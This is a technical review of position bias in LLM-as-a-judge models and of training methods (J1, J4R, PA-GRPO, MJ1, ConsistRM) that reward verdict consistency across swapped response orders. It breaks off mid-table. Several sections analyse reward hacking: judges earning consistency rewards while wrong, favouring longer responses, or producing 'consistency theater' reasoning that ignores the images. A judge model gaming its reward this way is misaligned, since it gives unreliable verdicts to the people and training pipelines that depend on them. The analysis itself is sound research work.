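Xu and colleagues also plotted the consistency of 11 judges on four benchmarks. Consistency was lowest on JudgeBench, the only one that focuses on reasoning, and generally fell as the tasks got harder. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the RM-R1 judges with 14 and 32 billion parameters had a consistency of 65.5% and 66.4%. The 7-billion-parameter version reached only 48.1%, but it often failed to format its output correctly.

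RM-R1-32B changed its verdict when the responses were swapped more often than CompassJudger-32B, which had no reinforcement learning (33.7% against 26.0% of pairs). But its average accuracy, calculated from the same results, was also higher (about 63% against 60%). These differences nearly offset each other, so each judge was right in both orders on about 46% of pairs. The judges differ in more than their training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

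In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several judges on six benchmarks with the responses in one fixed order, in the reverse order and in a random mixture. RRM-7B, another judge trained by reinforcement learning, scored 29.6% in one fixed order and 75.8% in the other on PPE-IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions. The version of RM-R1-7B built on Qwen 2.5 scored 81.8% and 69.9% in the two fixed orders on InfoBench.

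Only a flip can change whether a verdict is correct, so the difference in accuracy between the two orders can't exceed the flip rate. RRM-7B must therefore have flipped on at least 46.2% of the PPE-IFEval pairs. A small difference is much weaker evidence about the flip rate, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. J1 flipped on 36.7% of PPE Correctness pairs, though its accuracy differed by only 0.7 points between orders.

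This also limits what can be concluded from the best result in the test, which came from Rubric-ARM, a judge trained by Xu, Liu and colleagues. One model writes a checklist from the prompt, and another compares the responses against it. Both learned from correctness rewards, with shuffled responses and a small bonus for the judge's format. Rubric-ARM's accuracy varied by an average of 1.3 points across the three arrangements, compared with 4.6 and 6.2 for two versions of RM-R1-7B and 22.1 for RRM-7B.

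Xu, Liu and colleagues credit the shuffling for the stability, but they didn't train a version without it. Rubric-RM, a similar checklist-based judge trained only by imitation, varied by just 2.5 points. The checklist itself may account for much of the stability, since the order of the responses can't influence a checklist written before the model sees them.

### Are flips just guesses?

Xu and colleagues interpret inconsistency as random guessing. If that were right, a correctness reward could reduce flips only by teaching the judge to solve more problems.

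Their own results allow a check. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on every pair it can decide and tosses a coin on the rest. A coin flips on half of pairs and is wrong in both orders on a quarter, so the judge's both-wrong rate should be half its flip rate. If the guesses lean toward one position, it should be even lower. On ReasoningJudgeBench it was higher:

| Judge | Flip rate | Highest both-wrong rate that guessing explains | Actual both-wrong rate |
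|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-14B | 34.5% | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| RM-R1-32B | 33.7% | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| CompassJudger-7B | 32.8% | 16.4% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 13.3% | 28.3% |
| o1 | 12.5% | 6.2% | 14.4% |

Guessing nearly accounts for the errors of the two RM-R1 judges, but it explains less than half of the pairs that GPT-4o and o1 got wrong in both orders. On the remaining pairs, the two picked the worse response regardless of its position, although some of the labels may have been wrong.

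Random guessing doesn't explain the results of other judges. Llama-3.1-8B, answering without reasoning, changed its verdict on 74.8% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the responses was swapped, whereas random guessing would change it on about 50%. Random guessing also wouldn't produce RRM-7B's 46-point difference between orders.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* provides indirect evidence from repeated runs. Across ten runs on 650 questions, with 15 pairs of answers per question, the inconsistency rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. The standard deviation would have been closer to 0.5 points if the judge had chosen at random in each run whenever it couldn't decide, so many of the same pairs probably flipped each time.

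*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides the best evidence that flips contain information. Before a judge writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible verdict. Suppose it gives response X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first and 40% when X comes second. Its two verdicts disagree, but the average probability still favours X, at 65%.

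Wang and colleagues compared two ways of combining judgments from the two response orders for Llama-3.1-8B, which could also declare a tie. Taking a verdict from each order and then combining the verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities first and then taking one verdict gave 73.1%. The two methods are equally accurate when the orders agree, so the whole improvement came from pairs on which they disagreed, which means the judge wasn't just guessing on those pairs.

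In many pairs where the verdict flips, the judge seems to favor the better response, but less strongly than it favors a position. A correctness reward should be able to help on these pairs.

### Does written reasoning reduce order effects?

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues found that an untrained Llama-3.1-8B was much more consistent when it reasoned before giving a verdict. Besides the improvement on MT-Bench, its consistency rose from 31.5% to 76.2% on RewardBench and from 34.8% to 48.5% on JudgeBench. Reasoning made much less difference once they had trained the model with a method that also rewards agreement between its verdicts in the two orders. On MT-Bench, the trained model's consistency was 85.5% without written reasoning and 88.0% with it.

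Wang and colleagues, however, found that severe position bias became more common when judges wrote a brief explanation before the verdict. One likely reason is that the verdict is tied to the explanation the judge has already written. When GPT-4o compared pairs of responses on RewardBench, the average spread of the verdict probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. An explanation can therefore turn a slight lean toward the first response into a near-certain verdict for it.

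On RewardBench, using averaged probabilities, the explanation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2% but lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 88.6%. Smaller judges seem to need the written steps to compare two responses.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that increasing a model's reasoning depth improved consistency only slightly, while having judges write their own criteria first reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. The researchers attribute the inconsistency to judges applying different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. Inconsistency was about 200% higher when the answers were close in quality, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

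These findings are compatible if the effect of reasoning on position bias depends on what the reasoning contains. Reasoning that finds a real difference between the responses strengthens the judge's preference for the better one, which can outweigh position. Otherwise, the judge may just argue confidently for whichever response it already favoured. A correctness reward favours the first kind of reasoning only on pairs where it leads to more correct verdicts, which may be why verdicts still flip with response order on the hardest problems.

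## How do swapped-order training and consistency rewards work?

To make a swapped copy of a training pair, the trainer exchanges the two responses and switches the label between A and B. Some methods for reducing position bias treat the two orders as unrelated examples, and others calculate the reward or the advantage from both orders together.

A pair on which the judge always picks the first response is a useful test of each method, because the judge learns nothing from it under standard GRPO.

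### Balanced labels and swapped copies

With balanced labels, the judge has no overall incentive to favour one position, but it still reads each pair in only one order.

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained a judge to imitate GPT-4's judgments, which scored both answers and explained the scores. They added swapped copies to the training data as separate examples, which they called swap augmentation. In each copy, they exchanged the answers and scores and renumbered the answers in GPT-4's judgment, so that it still favoured the same answer. They objected that the usual remedy, counting a pair as a tie if swapping the answers changes the verdict, requires twice as much evaluation and doesn't make the judge itself more reliable.

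Zhu and colleagues tested swap augmentation on a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,500 examples. Consistency rose from 73.5% to 78.9%, but agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. Training on 10,000 ordinary examples instead gave almost the same consistency, 78.3%, and better agreement, 78.9%. A judge therefore seems to learn more from new pairs than from swapped copies. However, the copies are free, whereas the team spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments.

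In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning for each order, so swapping the responses means changing only the correct letter, not editing a written judgment. But GRPO still treats the two copies as unrelated problems, so training on both orders doesn't help with a pair if the judge always picks whichever response comes first.

The rollouts in a group often all give the same verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge trained with GRPO on 262,834 examples, which included each pair in both orders, and the rollouts agreed in 78% of groups. Many of those verdicts were probably correct, but whether they were right or wrong, a reward for correctness alone would teach the judge nothing from these groups, because every rollout in a group would get the same reward.

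That judge also scores both responses, and its reward includes a penalty that grows with the distance between its ratings and the reference ratings. If every rollout picks the wrong response, those that prefer it by a smaller margin tend to receive smaller penalties, so training still pushes the judge toward the better response. The penalty provides a training signal within each order but doesn't link the two orders.

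### J1's reward for being right in both orders

Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair into the same training batch. With an ordinary correctness reward, this hardly changes the judge's incentives, but updates that favor the first position and updates that favor the second can cancel within one batch instead of over many.

They also trained a version of J1 with a stricter reward, which they call a verdict consistency reward:

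$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdicts in both orders are correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A flip earns nothing, and neither do two wrong verdicts.

Applying this rule requires choosing which verdicts to compare. J1 samples five rollouts per prompt, so each order of a pair has five verdicts. The 2025 version of the paper doesn't explain how J1 matches verdicts across the two orders, even in its appendix on training. The simplest method would be to match the first rollout in one order with the first in the other, and so on. Another would be to compare each rollout's verdict with the majority verdict in the other order.

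With one-to-one matching, a correct rollout gets a reward of 1 only if its partner in the swapped order is also correct. If the judge is right in the other order with probability *p*, a correct verdict gets an average reward of *p* and a wrong one gets 0, so the incentive to be right in one order depends on how often the judge is right in the other.

This makes the reward noisy. Suppose the judge is right in all five rollouts in one order but in only one of five in the other. Only one matched pair is correct in both orders, so that pair gets a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. In the weaker order, the correct rollout has an advantage of +2 and each wrong one has −0.5, just as with an ordinary reward. In the stronger order, all five rollouts are correct, but the one that happened to be paired with the other order's correct rollout has an advantage of +2 and the rest have −0.5.

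If the judge always picks the first response, every matched pair contains one wrong verdict under either way of matching, so all ten rollouts earn 0 and the judge learns nothing from the stricter reward. That reward can help only when the judge is sometimes right in both orders.

The stricter reward seems to have been an experiment rather than part of J1's main training method. The 8-billion-parameter judge in the paper's main comparisons has the same scores as the version trained on both orders with the ordinary reward.

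Researchers also use the term "consistency reward" for rules that don't involve swapping. In *FairJudge* (2026), the "Consistency Reward" for a comparison is 2 if the verdict agrees with two reference scores and 0 if it doesn't, so it rewards correctness. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* loses half a point when its scores contradict its own ranking, but this check also uses only a single rollout.

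### J4R's two averages

J4R's training method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), links the two orders through the advantage instead of the reward. Xu and colleagues treat prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways as the same problem. For a judge, these prompts are the two orders of a pair.

The reward depends on a single verdict. A correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0, plus 0.5 for a well-formatted output or minus 0.5 for a badly formatted one. The trainer samples 16 rollouts in each order. This costs no more than sampling 32 in one order, as standard GRPO would with the same group size. The advantage of a rollout with reward R is then the sum of two terms:

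$$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \text{mean}_{\text{both}}}{\text{std}_{\text{both}}} + \frac{R - \text{mean}_{\text{own}}}{\text{std}_{\text{own}}}$$

The first term, the *joint advantage*, compares the rollout with all 32 rollouts. The second, the *within-order advantage*, compares it only with the 16 in its own order.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that does well in one order and badly in the other. In order 1, twelve rollouts receive a reward of 1.5 and four receive 1.0, for a mean of 1.375 and a standard deviation of 0.217. In order 2, twelve receive 0 and four receive 1.0, for a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Across both orders, the mean is 0.813 and the standard deviation is 0.658.

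| Order | Reward | Rollouts | Within-order advantage | Joint advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 12 | +0.577 | +1.044 | +1.621 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4 | −1.732 | +0.285 | −1.447 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4 | +1.732 | +0.285 | +2.017 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | −0.577 | −1.234 | −1.811 |

(For the reward of 1.0 in order 2, the paper gives a joint advantage of 1.732. This appears to be a misprint for 0.285, since the paper's own sum of 2.017 is 1.732 + 0.285.)

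A reward of 1.0 is the worst result in order 1 and the best in order 2, but the joint advantage is the same for both. Used alone, it would slightly reinforce the worst rollouts in order 1 and reinforce the best ones in order 2 too weakly. Adding the within-order advantage corrects both problems.

However, the example's rewards of 1.0 and 0 can't occur under J4R's own rules, which allow only 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. If every output is well formatted, a right verdict always earns 1.5 and a wrong one 0.5. Both averages then lie between these two values, so neither term can encourage a wrong verdict or discourage a right one. This is a more realistic version, with 12 of 16 verdicts correct in order 1 and 4 of 16 in order 2:

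| Order | Verdict | Rollouts | Within-order advantage | Joint advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 12 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.58 |
| 1 | Wrong | 4 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −2.73 |
| 2 | Right | 4 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +2.73 |
| 2 | Wrong | 12 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

The two terms differ only when the judge is more accurate in one order than in the other. If it is right equally often in both, the two averages are the same and the sum is twice the standard advantage.

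Within-order and joint advantages differ most when the judge always picks the first response. All 16 rollouts are then right in one order and all 16 are wrong in the other, so the within-order advantages are zero. The joint advantages are +1 for every rollout in the order the judge gets right and −1 for every rollout in the other, so training with them reinforces the reasoning in the +1 rollouts and discourages the reasoning in the −1 rollouts.

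This may still teach the judge little about which response to choose. In the failing order, every rollout reaches the wrong verdict, so training discourages everything the judge tried without giving it a correct example. If the judge is almost certain of its wrong verdict, discouraging that verdict barely changes its probability. The main effect is probably more varied reasoning in the failing order, which could eventually produce a correct rollout to reinforce.

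EIS-GRPO also updates the judge separately for each order. When B is the correct answer in the swapped order, training makes B more likely only after the swapped prompt. Xu and colleagues contrast this with NoisyRollout, a method for models that read images. NoisyRollout samples some answers from distorted images but updates the model as if it had seen the originals. Doing the same with swapped responses would teach the judge to answer B in response to the original prompt, where A is correct.

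The number of rollouts also seems to matter. On ReasoningJudgeBench, judges trained with 32 and 64 rollouts per pair were about 80% consistent, compared with 75% for 16 and 72% for 24. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method needs large groups of rollouts to contrast the two orders. But consistency was lower with 24 rollouts than with 16, so some of these differences may be variation between training runs.

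### PA-GRPO's reward for agreement

Permutation-Aware GRPO (PA-GRPO), from Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, links the two orders in both the advantage and the reward. It samples eight rollouts in each order and matches them one to one by number. The reward for each rollout is

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{length}} + r_{\text{format}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{agreement}}$$

The accuracy term is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The agreement term is +1 if the rollout and its partner choose the same response and −1 if they don't, regardless of which response is better. Length adjusts the total by at most 0.1, and format by at most 0.3. The weight λ is 1 by default, though Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also tried 0.5 and 2.

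Ignoring length and format, a verdict earns 0 if its partner is wrong. If its partner is correct, the verdict earns 2 if it is also correct and −2 if it is wrong.

PA-GRPO's incentives are closer to J1's than the formulas suggest. In both methods, a rollout whose partner is wrong gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong. If the partner is correct, a right verdict earns 4 points more than a wrong one in PA-GRPO and 1 point more in J1 with one-to-one matching. Because GRPO rescales rewards, the two methods give an individual rollout much the same incentive when λ is 1. They differ in how they reward a matched pair as a whole, because PA-GRPO gives a higher total reward for two wrong verdicts that agree (0) than for a flip (−2).

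PA-GRPO then calculates only a joint advantage, which normalizes each rollout's reward using the mean and standard deviation of all 16 rewards. If the judge always picks the first response, every matched pair disagrees. Correct rollouts receive 0 and wrong ones −2, so their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as J4R's joint advantages in this case. The agreement term subtracts 1 point from every rollout, so it doesn't affect the advantages, and the learning signal comes entirely from the joint average.

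Zheng, Yuan and colleagues chose training data that makes order effects more prominent. They first ran Llama-3.1-8B on each Chatbot Arena pair in both orders and kept only the pairs on which its verdict changed. Unlike a random sample, nearly all of these pairs show position bias from the start, though some verdicts may have changed by chance.

They also apply the method to multiple-choice questions with four options. Using all 24 orders would take a lot of compute, so they use four rotations and the reverse order. A rollout gets the agreement bonus if it matches the single most common answer across all five orders.

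In the standard swap, a response that moves from first to second place also changes its label from A to B. To separate these effects, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested the trained Llama judge on JudgeBench, changing labels and order separately and together. The judge was 79.0% consistent when only the labels changed, 58.3% when both changed, as in training, and 45.5% when only the order changed. A judge trained on the combined swap can therefore remain very sensitive to order alone.

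### MJ1's swap inside the reasoning

Matching rollouts by chance adds noise to PA-GRPO, and to J1 if it also matches them one to one. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) avoids this problem by making each rollout's partner from the rollout itself. Its judge compares responses that can contain images as well as text. The judge describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks the claims against its descriptions, evaluates both responses, and scores each from 1 to 10, with no ties allowed.

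After the judge finishes a rollout, the training program does the following:

1. It exchanges the two responses in the prompt.
2. It exchanges the references to response A and response B in the judge's descriptions, claims and checks.
3. It deletes the evaluation and the scores, and has the judge write them again with random sampling turned off.
4. It checks whether the preferred label has changed from A to B, or from B to A. If so, the judge has chosen the same response again, and the rollout earns a consistency reward of 1.

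The total reward also includes 1 for a correct verdict and up to 0.2 for the format. The trainer samples 32 rollouts for each example and makes a swapped copy of each. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average over all 64, without division by the standard deviation.

The copy keeps most of the original reasoning, so a changed verdict is much less likely to come from the judge taking a different approach the second time. The judge also rewrites only the end of its reasoning, which takes less compute than starting again.

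However, this tests only the last two steps. Suppose the judge reads whichever response comes second less carefully and misses an error in it. After the swap, that response comes first, but the judge still has its original notes, which don't mention the error. It may well choose the same response again and earn the reward. If it had reread both responses in the new order, it might have noticed the error and changed its verdict.

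Before Kumar and colleagues added this reward, the judge picked response A about twice as often as B in each training batch, although the labels were balanced. Afterwards, it picked them almost equally often. These rates don't show how often its verdict still changed when the two responses were swapped.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could in principle earn the reward through "consistency theater", writing coherent reasoning that ignores the images but still produces the same choice after the swap. They skip any example on which all 32 original verdicts are wrong, so that the judge can't earn rewards there just for formatting. This also means a judge that always picks the first response learns nothing from an example in which the better response originally came second.

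### Does the joint advantage work by itself?

PA-GRPO uses the joint advantage without a within-order term, but J4R reports that the joint advantage gave almost no improvement by itself.

The comparison covers three ways of calculating the advantage when training CompassJudger-7B, each with 16 rollouts in each order and the same number of updates. In the table, RJB stands for ReasoningJudgeBench.

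| Advantage used in training | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | JudgeBench, consistency | RJB, consistent accuracy | RJB, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| Within-order only | 51.1% | 76.0% | 38.8% | 71.6% |
| Joint only | 49.1% | 69.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% |
| Sum of both | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

When trained with the joint advantage alone, the judge was right in both orders on 172 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the same number as before training. Its other results also barely changed, so it seems to have learned almost nothing.

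Zheng, Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the within-order advantage with the joint one and leaving out the agreement reward. On MT-Bench, average accuracy rose from 75.7% to 76.6% and consistency from 80.6% to 84.2%. On JudgeBench, average accuracy rose from 48.2% to 49.3%, but consistency fell slightly, from 56.1% to 55.4%. These differences are small, but the judge's accuracy was well above the untrained model's on both benchmarks, so it clearly still learned.

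Xu and colleagues argue that the joint advantage reinforces rare successes in the weaker order too little. In the realistic version of their example, those successes get an advantage of +1.00 instead of +1.73, so they are still reinforced, but less strongly.

Standard theory also makes a complete failure surprising. Subtracting an average from the rewards is meant to reduce noise, and it shouldn't change which verdicts training favours in the long run. Learning the right verdict in one order depends on the gap between the advantages of right and wrong rollouts. In the same example, this gap is 2.31 with the within-order average and 2.00 with the joint one. With the joint advantage, the judge should therefore learn slightly more slowly on such a pair, and at the same speed on pairs where it is equally accurate in both orders.

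The two experiments differ in several ways that might matter:

| | J4R | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | CompassJudger-7B, already trained as a judge | Llama-3.1-8B, a general chat model |
| Training pairs | About 10,000 pairs on maths and reading comprehension | Chatbot Arena pairs on which Llama's verdict changed with the order |
| Labels | Checkable answers | Human votes |
| Rollouts per order | 16 | 8 |
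| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001, updating only small added matrices (LoRA) |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Repeated runs | None reported | Average of three |

One plausible reason the joint advantage does better in PA-GRPO is the selection of training pairs. The joint advantage differs most from the within-order advantage on pairs where accuracy depends on the order, and PA-GRPO trains almost entirely on such pairs. The starting model probably matters too, since an ordinary chat model can gain a lot just by learning to give a clear verdict, which CompassJudger could already do.

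But neither difference explains why J4R's joint version did worse than its within-order version. On pairs where order makes little difference, the two should have behaved almost identically. If all three J4R versions used the same learning rate, it can't fully explain the result either, because the other two improved. Extra noise could have contributed, although the most successful version included the same joint term. With no repeated runs reported, it is hard to rule out a failed training run or a coding error.

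In both papers, two components also worked much better together than either did alone. On JudgeBench, J4R's consistent accuracy rose by 2.0 points with the within-order advantage alone, did not change with the joint advantage alone, and rose by 7.7 points with both. On the same benchmark, PA-GRPO's Llama judge lost 0.2 points of average accuracy relative to plain GRPO with the agreement reward alone, gained 1.1 points with the joint advantage alone, and gained 8.9 points with both.

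The formulas don't predict such large interactions. Training each of J4R's three versions several times, on both J4R's own training pairs and PA-GRPO's order-sensitive ones, would show whether the joint advantage depends on the data or the original result was a chance failure.

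## Can a judge earn a consistency reward while being wrong?

A judge can earn a consistency reward while being wrong under most of these rules. PA-GRPO and MJ1 reward a judge for choosing the same response in both orders, even when that response is wrong. J1's stricter reward gives nothing for a wrong verdict. Some newer methods train judges without labels, so agreement earns the same reward whether the chosen response is right or wrong.

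### What each rule pays

The table shows what a rollout earns, depending on its own verdict and the verdict in the swapped order. It leaves out the small rewards for format and length and assumes J1 matches rollouts one to one. The last column shows rewards under the simplest rule that uses no labels, which gives 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement.

| Verdict | Swapped verdict | J1's stricter reward | PA-GRPO (λ = 1) | MJ1 | Agreement only |
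|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In PA-GRPO and MJ1, a wrong verdict that stays the same when the two responses are swapped earns the same reward as a right verdict that changes. These equal rewards alone don't show which way training pushes the judge, although they look like a serious flaw. GRPO compares rollouts with each other, so the direction depends on how much more a right verdict earns than a wrong one.

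### How much a right verdict gains

This calculation is based on the three papers' published rules but doesn't appear in any of them. Suppose the judge is right in the swapped order with probability *q*, whatever its verdict in the first order. To put the rules on one scale, let a right verdict be worth 1, a wrong verdict 0, and agreement between the two verdicts λ.

- Under J1's stricter reward, which pays only when both verdicts are right, the gain from being right is *q*.
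- With an added agreement term, a right verdict earns 1 + λ*q* and a wrong one earns λ(1 − *q*). The gain is 1 + λ(2*q* − 1).
- Without labels, a right verdict earns *q* and a wrong one earns 1 − *q*. The gain is 2*q* − 1.

PA-GRPO uses +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which doubles every gain, but GRPO's rescaling removes the difference.

| Rule | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.75 | *q* = 1 |
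|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| J1's stricter reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Correctness plus agreement, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Correctness plus agreement, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Correctness plus agreement, λ = 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Agreement only | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

At λ = 1 the gain is 2*q*, double J1's. Although the added term rewards consistent errors, it never makes a wrong verdict the better choice at this weight. At λ = 2, a wrong verdict is the better choice whenever *q* is below 1/4. For larger weights this threshold is (λ − 1)/2λ, which approaches 1/2 as λ grows. Without labels, the threshold is 1/2.

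All the consistency rules also weaken the incentive to be right on the pairs where the judge most needs it, those it nearly always gets wrong. A correctness reward gives full reward for a rare correct verdict on such a pair, but J1's rule gives almost none on average because the verdict in the swapped order is probably wrong.

Position bias makes *q* differ between the two orders. For example, a judge trained without labels might be right 90% of the time when the better response comes first and 20% when it comes second. When the better response comes first, *q* is 0.2, so the gain is −0.6 and training pushes toward the wrong response. When it comes second, *q* is 0.9, so the gain is +0.8 and training pushes toward the right one. The judge should end up right in both orders, because the second push is stronger and training moves a 20% probability more easily than a 90% one.

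With starting accuracies of 80% and 10%, the same calculation ends with the judge wrong in both orders. If the judge learns the two orders separately, agreement training turns a flip into a consistent success when its average accuracy on that pair starts above 50%, and into a consistent failure when it starts below. This gives some reason for optimism, since Wang and colleagues found that averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders often recovers the right answer when its two verdicts disagree.

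Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested three values of the weight λ when training Llama-3.1-8B with PA-GRPO. Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered average accuracy on all four judging benchmarks, by 0.3 to 1.2 points, and raised consistency on only two, by less than a point. On MT-Bench, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.5% while consistency rose from 88.0% to 88.6%. The calculation predicts a loss of accuracy, but this loss is too small to confirm it.

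### A higher reward without better judgment

J1's stricter reward never pays for a wrong verdict, yet it can still rise when the judge hasn't become any better at telling good responses from bad ones. The three hypothetical judges that are right half the time show how. These are their average rewards per verdict, with λ = 1 in the third column of rewards:

| Judge | Correctness only | J1's stricter reward | Correctness plus agreement | Agreement only |
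|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the longer response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

A judge that switches from guessing to choosing answers by length doubles its reward under J1's rule, from 0.25 to 0.5. A correctness reward would be 0.5 with either strategy.

Training could lead a judge to earn the consistency reward while being wrong. Suppose it picks the longer response 60% of the time in either order. On pairs where the longer response is better, *q* is 0.6, so under J1's rule a right verdict gains 0.6. On pairs where the shorter one is better, a right verdict gains only 0.4. The first group therefore strengthens the preference for length more than the second weakens it. With a correctness reward, the two effects would cancel. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the difference but doesn't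 reverse it.

The same mechanism also strengthens a preference for quality, because a consistency reward amplifies any preference that depends on the responses themselves, whether or not it is useful. J1's rule and a moderate agreement term at least keep the labels in the reward, so a judge whose preference is right 70% of the time earns more than one whose preference is right 50% of the time. Without labels, the two judges earn the same if they apply their preferences equally consistently.

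### Shared reasoning and "consistency theater"

The calculation above assumes that the two verdicts are independent. This is reasonable for J1 and PA-GRPO because they sample reasoning separately in each order. For a given pair and the current judge, the sample in one order doesn't affect the sample in the other.

MJ1 breaks this assumption on purpose. Its swapped copy reuses the judge's notes, so any mistake in them carries over to the second verdict.

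Let *q*₁ therefore be the chance that the copy is right when the original is right, and *q*₀ the chance that it is right when the original is wrong. A right verdict earns 1 + *q*₁ on average and a wrong one earns 1 − *q*₀, so the gain from being right is *q*₁ + *q*₀. If the verdicts are independent, both probabilities equal *q* and the gain is 2*q*, as before. With shared notes, *q*₁ might be 0.95 and *q*₀ 0.1, so the gain would be 1.05, compared with 1 for a plain correctness reward.

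In that case the consistency reward adds almost nothing to the incentive to be right. It mainly rewards verdicts that follow from the notes, whether or not the notes are accurate. But the gain can't become negative, so MJ1 avoids the risk that a large λ creates with independent rollouts.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the reward also encourages the judge to look at the images, because the final scores depend on the checks, which depend on the descriptions, and a high reward reinforces all three.

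They also concede that their argument shows that using the images is enough to earn a high reward, but not that it is necessary. A judge might still earn one through consistency theater, writing notes that ignore the images. They don't rule this out, but they consider it difficult because the judge has to commit to its descriptions before it writes the claims and the verdict. They compare the difficulty to that of faking a chain of reasoning.

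Writing the descriptions before the verdict is weaker protection than it seems, because the judge has already read both responses. It could favor one based on the text alone and then describe the images in a way that supports that choice. The swapped copy would reuse those descriptions and lead to the same verdict.

A judge that relies only on the text could earn more than one that uses the images. If the text-only judge is right on 60% of pairs and never changes its choice when the order is swapped, its average reward is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. A judge that uses the images, is right on 70% of pairs and keeps its choice on 80% earns 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5.

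Kumar and colleagues tested whether an untrained model's consistency depends on the images, using 500 examples from each of two tasks. They showed the model the real images, a blank grey square, or images from other examples. Consistency was highest with the real images, lower with the blank square, and lowest with images from other examples. Accuracy approached chance whenever the real images were replaced.

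The paper attributes the low consistency with the wrong images to a conflict between accurate descriptions and claims about a different picture. With a blank square, the model could invent descriptions that happened to fit the claims. The experiment shows that consistency normally depends on the images. But the model's verdicts were more consistent when it invented details than when it accurately described the wrong picture, and inventing details that fit is close to what consistency theater would look like. Since the model was untrained, the test also can't show what it would learn if it were rewarded for consistency.

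The correctness reward is the main protection against reasoning that only appears to use the images, and it works only on pairs where the text alone isn't enough. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that on other pairs the swap adds no further pressure to use the images.

### Majority votes as labels

Human labels are expensive, so several groups have tried to replace them with a model's agreement with itself. In majority-vote training, also called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the program samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the rollouts that gave it.

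This can reward a judge for wrong verdicts and penalize it for correct ones. If three of five rollouts choose the worse response, the majority vote labels that response as better. GRPO then gives the three wrong rollouts an advantage of +0.82 each and the two correct ones −1.22 each.

*Co-RL* (2026) proves that when answers are simply right or wrong, majority-vote training raises the model's chance of being right if that chance is above 1/2 and lowers it if it is below. At exactly 1/2 the balance is unstable, so any small deviation grows. The agreement reward above has the same threshold, although there the model agrees with a swapped verdict instead of a vote. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes majority-vote training as a race between the leading answers that locks in early.

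### ConsistRM

To make majority votes more stable, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, added a memory of earlier labels. Their pairwise judge samples eight rollouts for each pair, all in the same response order. The program then makes a *pseudo-label*, a substitute for a human label, in three steps:

1. It counts each vote for the first response as −1 and each vote for the second as +1, and takes the average.
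2. It averages the pseudo-labels that the same pair received earlier in training, starting with one from the untrained judge.
3. It adds the two averages. A negative sum makes the first response the pseudo-label, and a positive sum makes it the second. If the sum is zero, every rollout earns 0.

Suppose five rollouts choose the first response and three choose the second, for an average of −0.25. If the average of the earlier labels is +0.5, the sum is +0.25 and the second response becomes the pseudo-label. The three rollouts in the minority earn +1 and the other five earn −1.

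A second reward depends on the judge's written reasoning, called a critique. The program converts each critique into a vector that represents its meaning, then measures how similar it is to the others. The most similar critiques earn an extra 0.1 if their verdicts match the pseudo-label. Liang and colleagues reason that a judgment is more reliable when several critiques make the same points. An unreadable output receives −5.

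They trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and tested each version on five benchmarks. The JudgeBench column shows consistent accuracy.

| Training | RewardBench | PPE Preference | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | Average |
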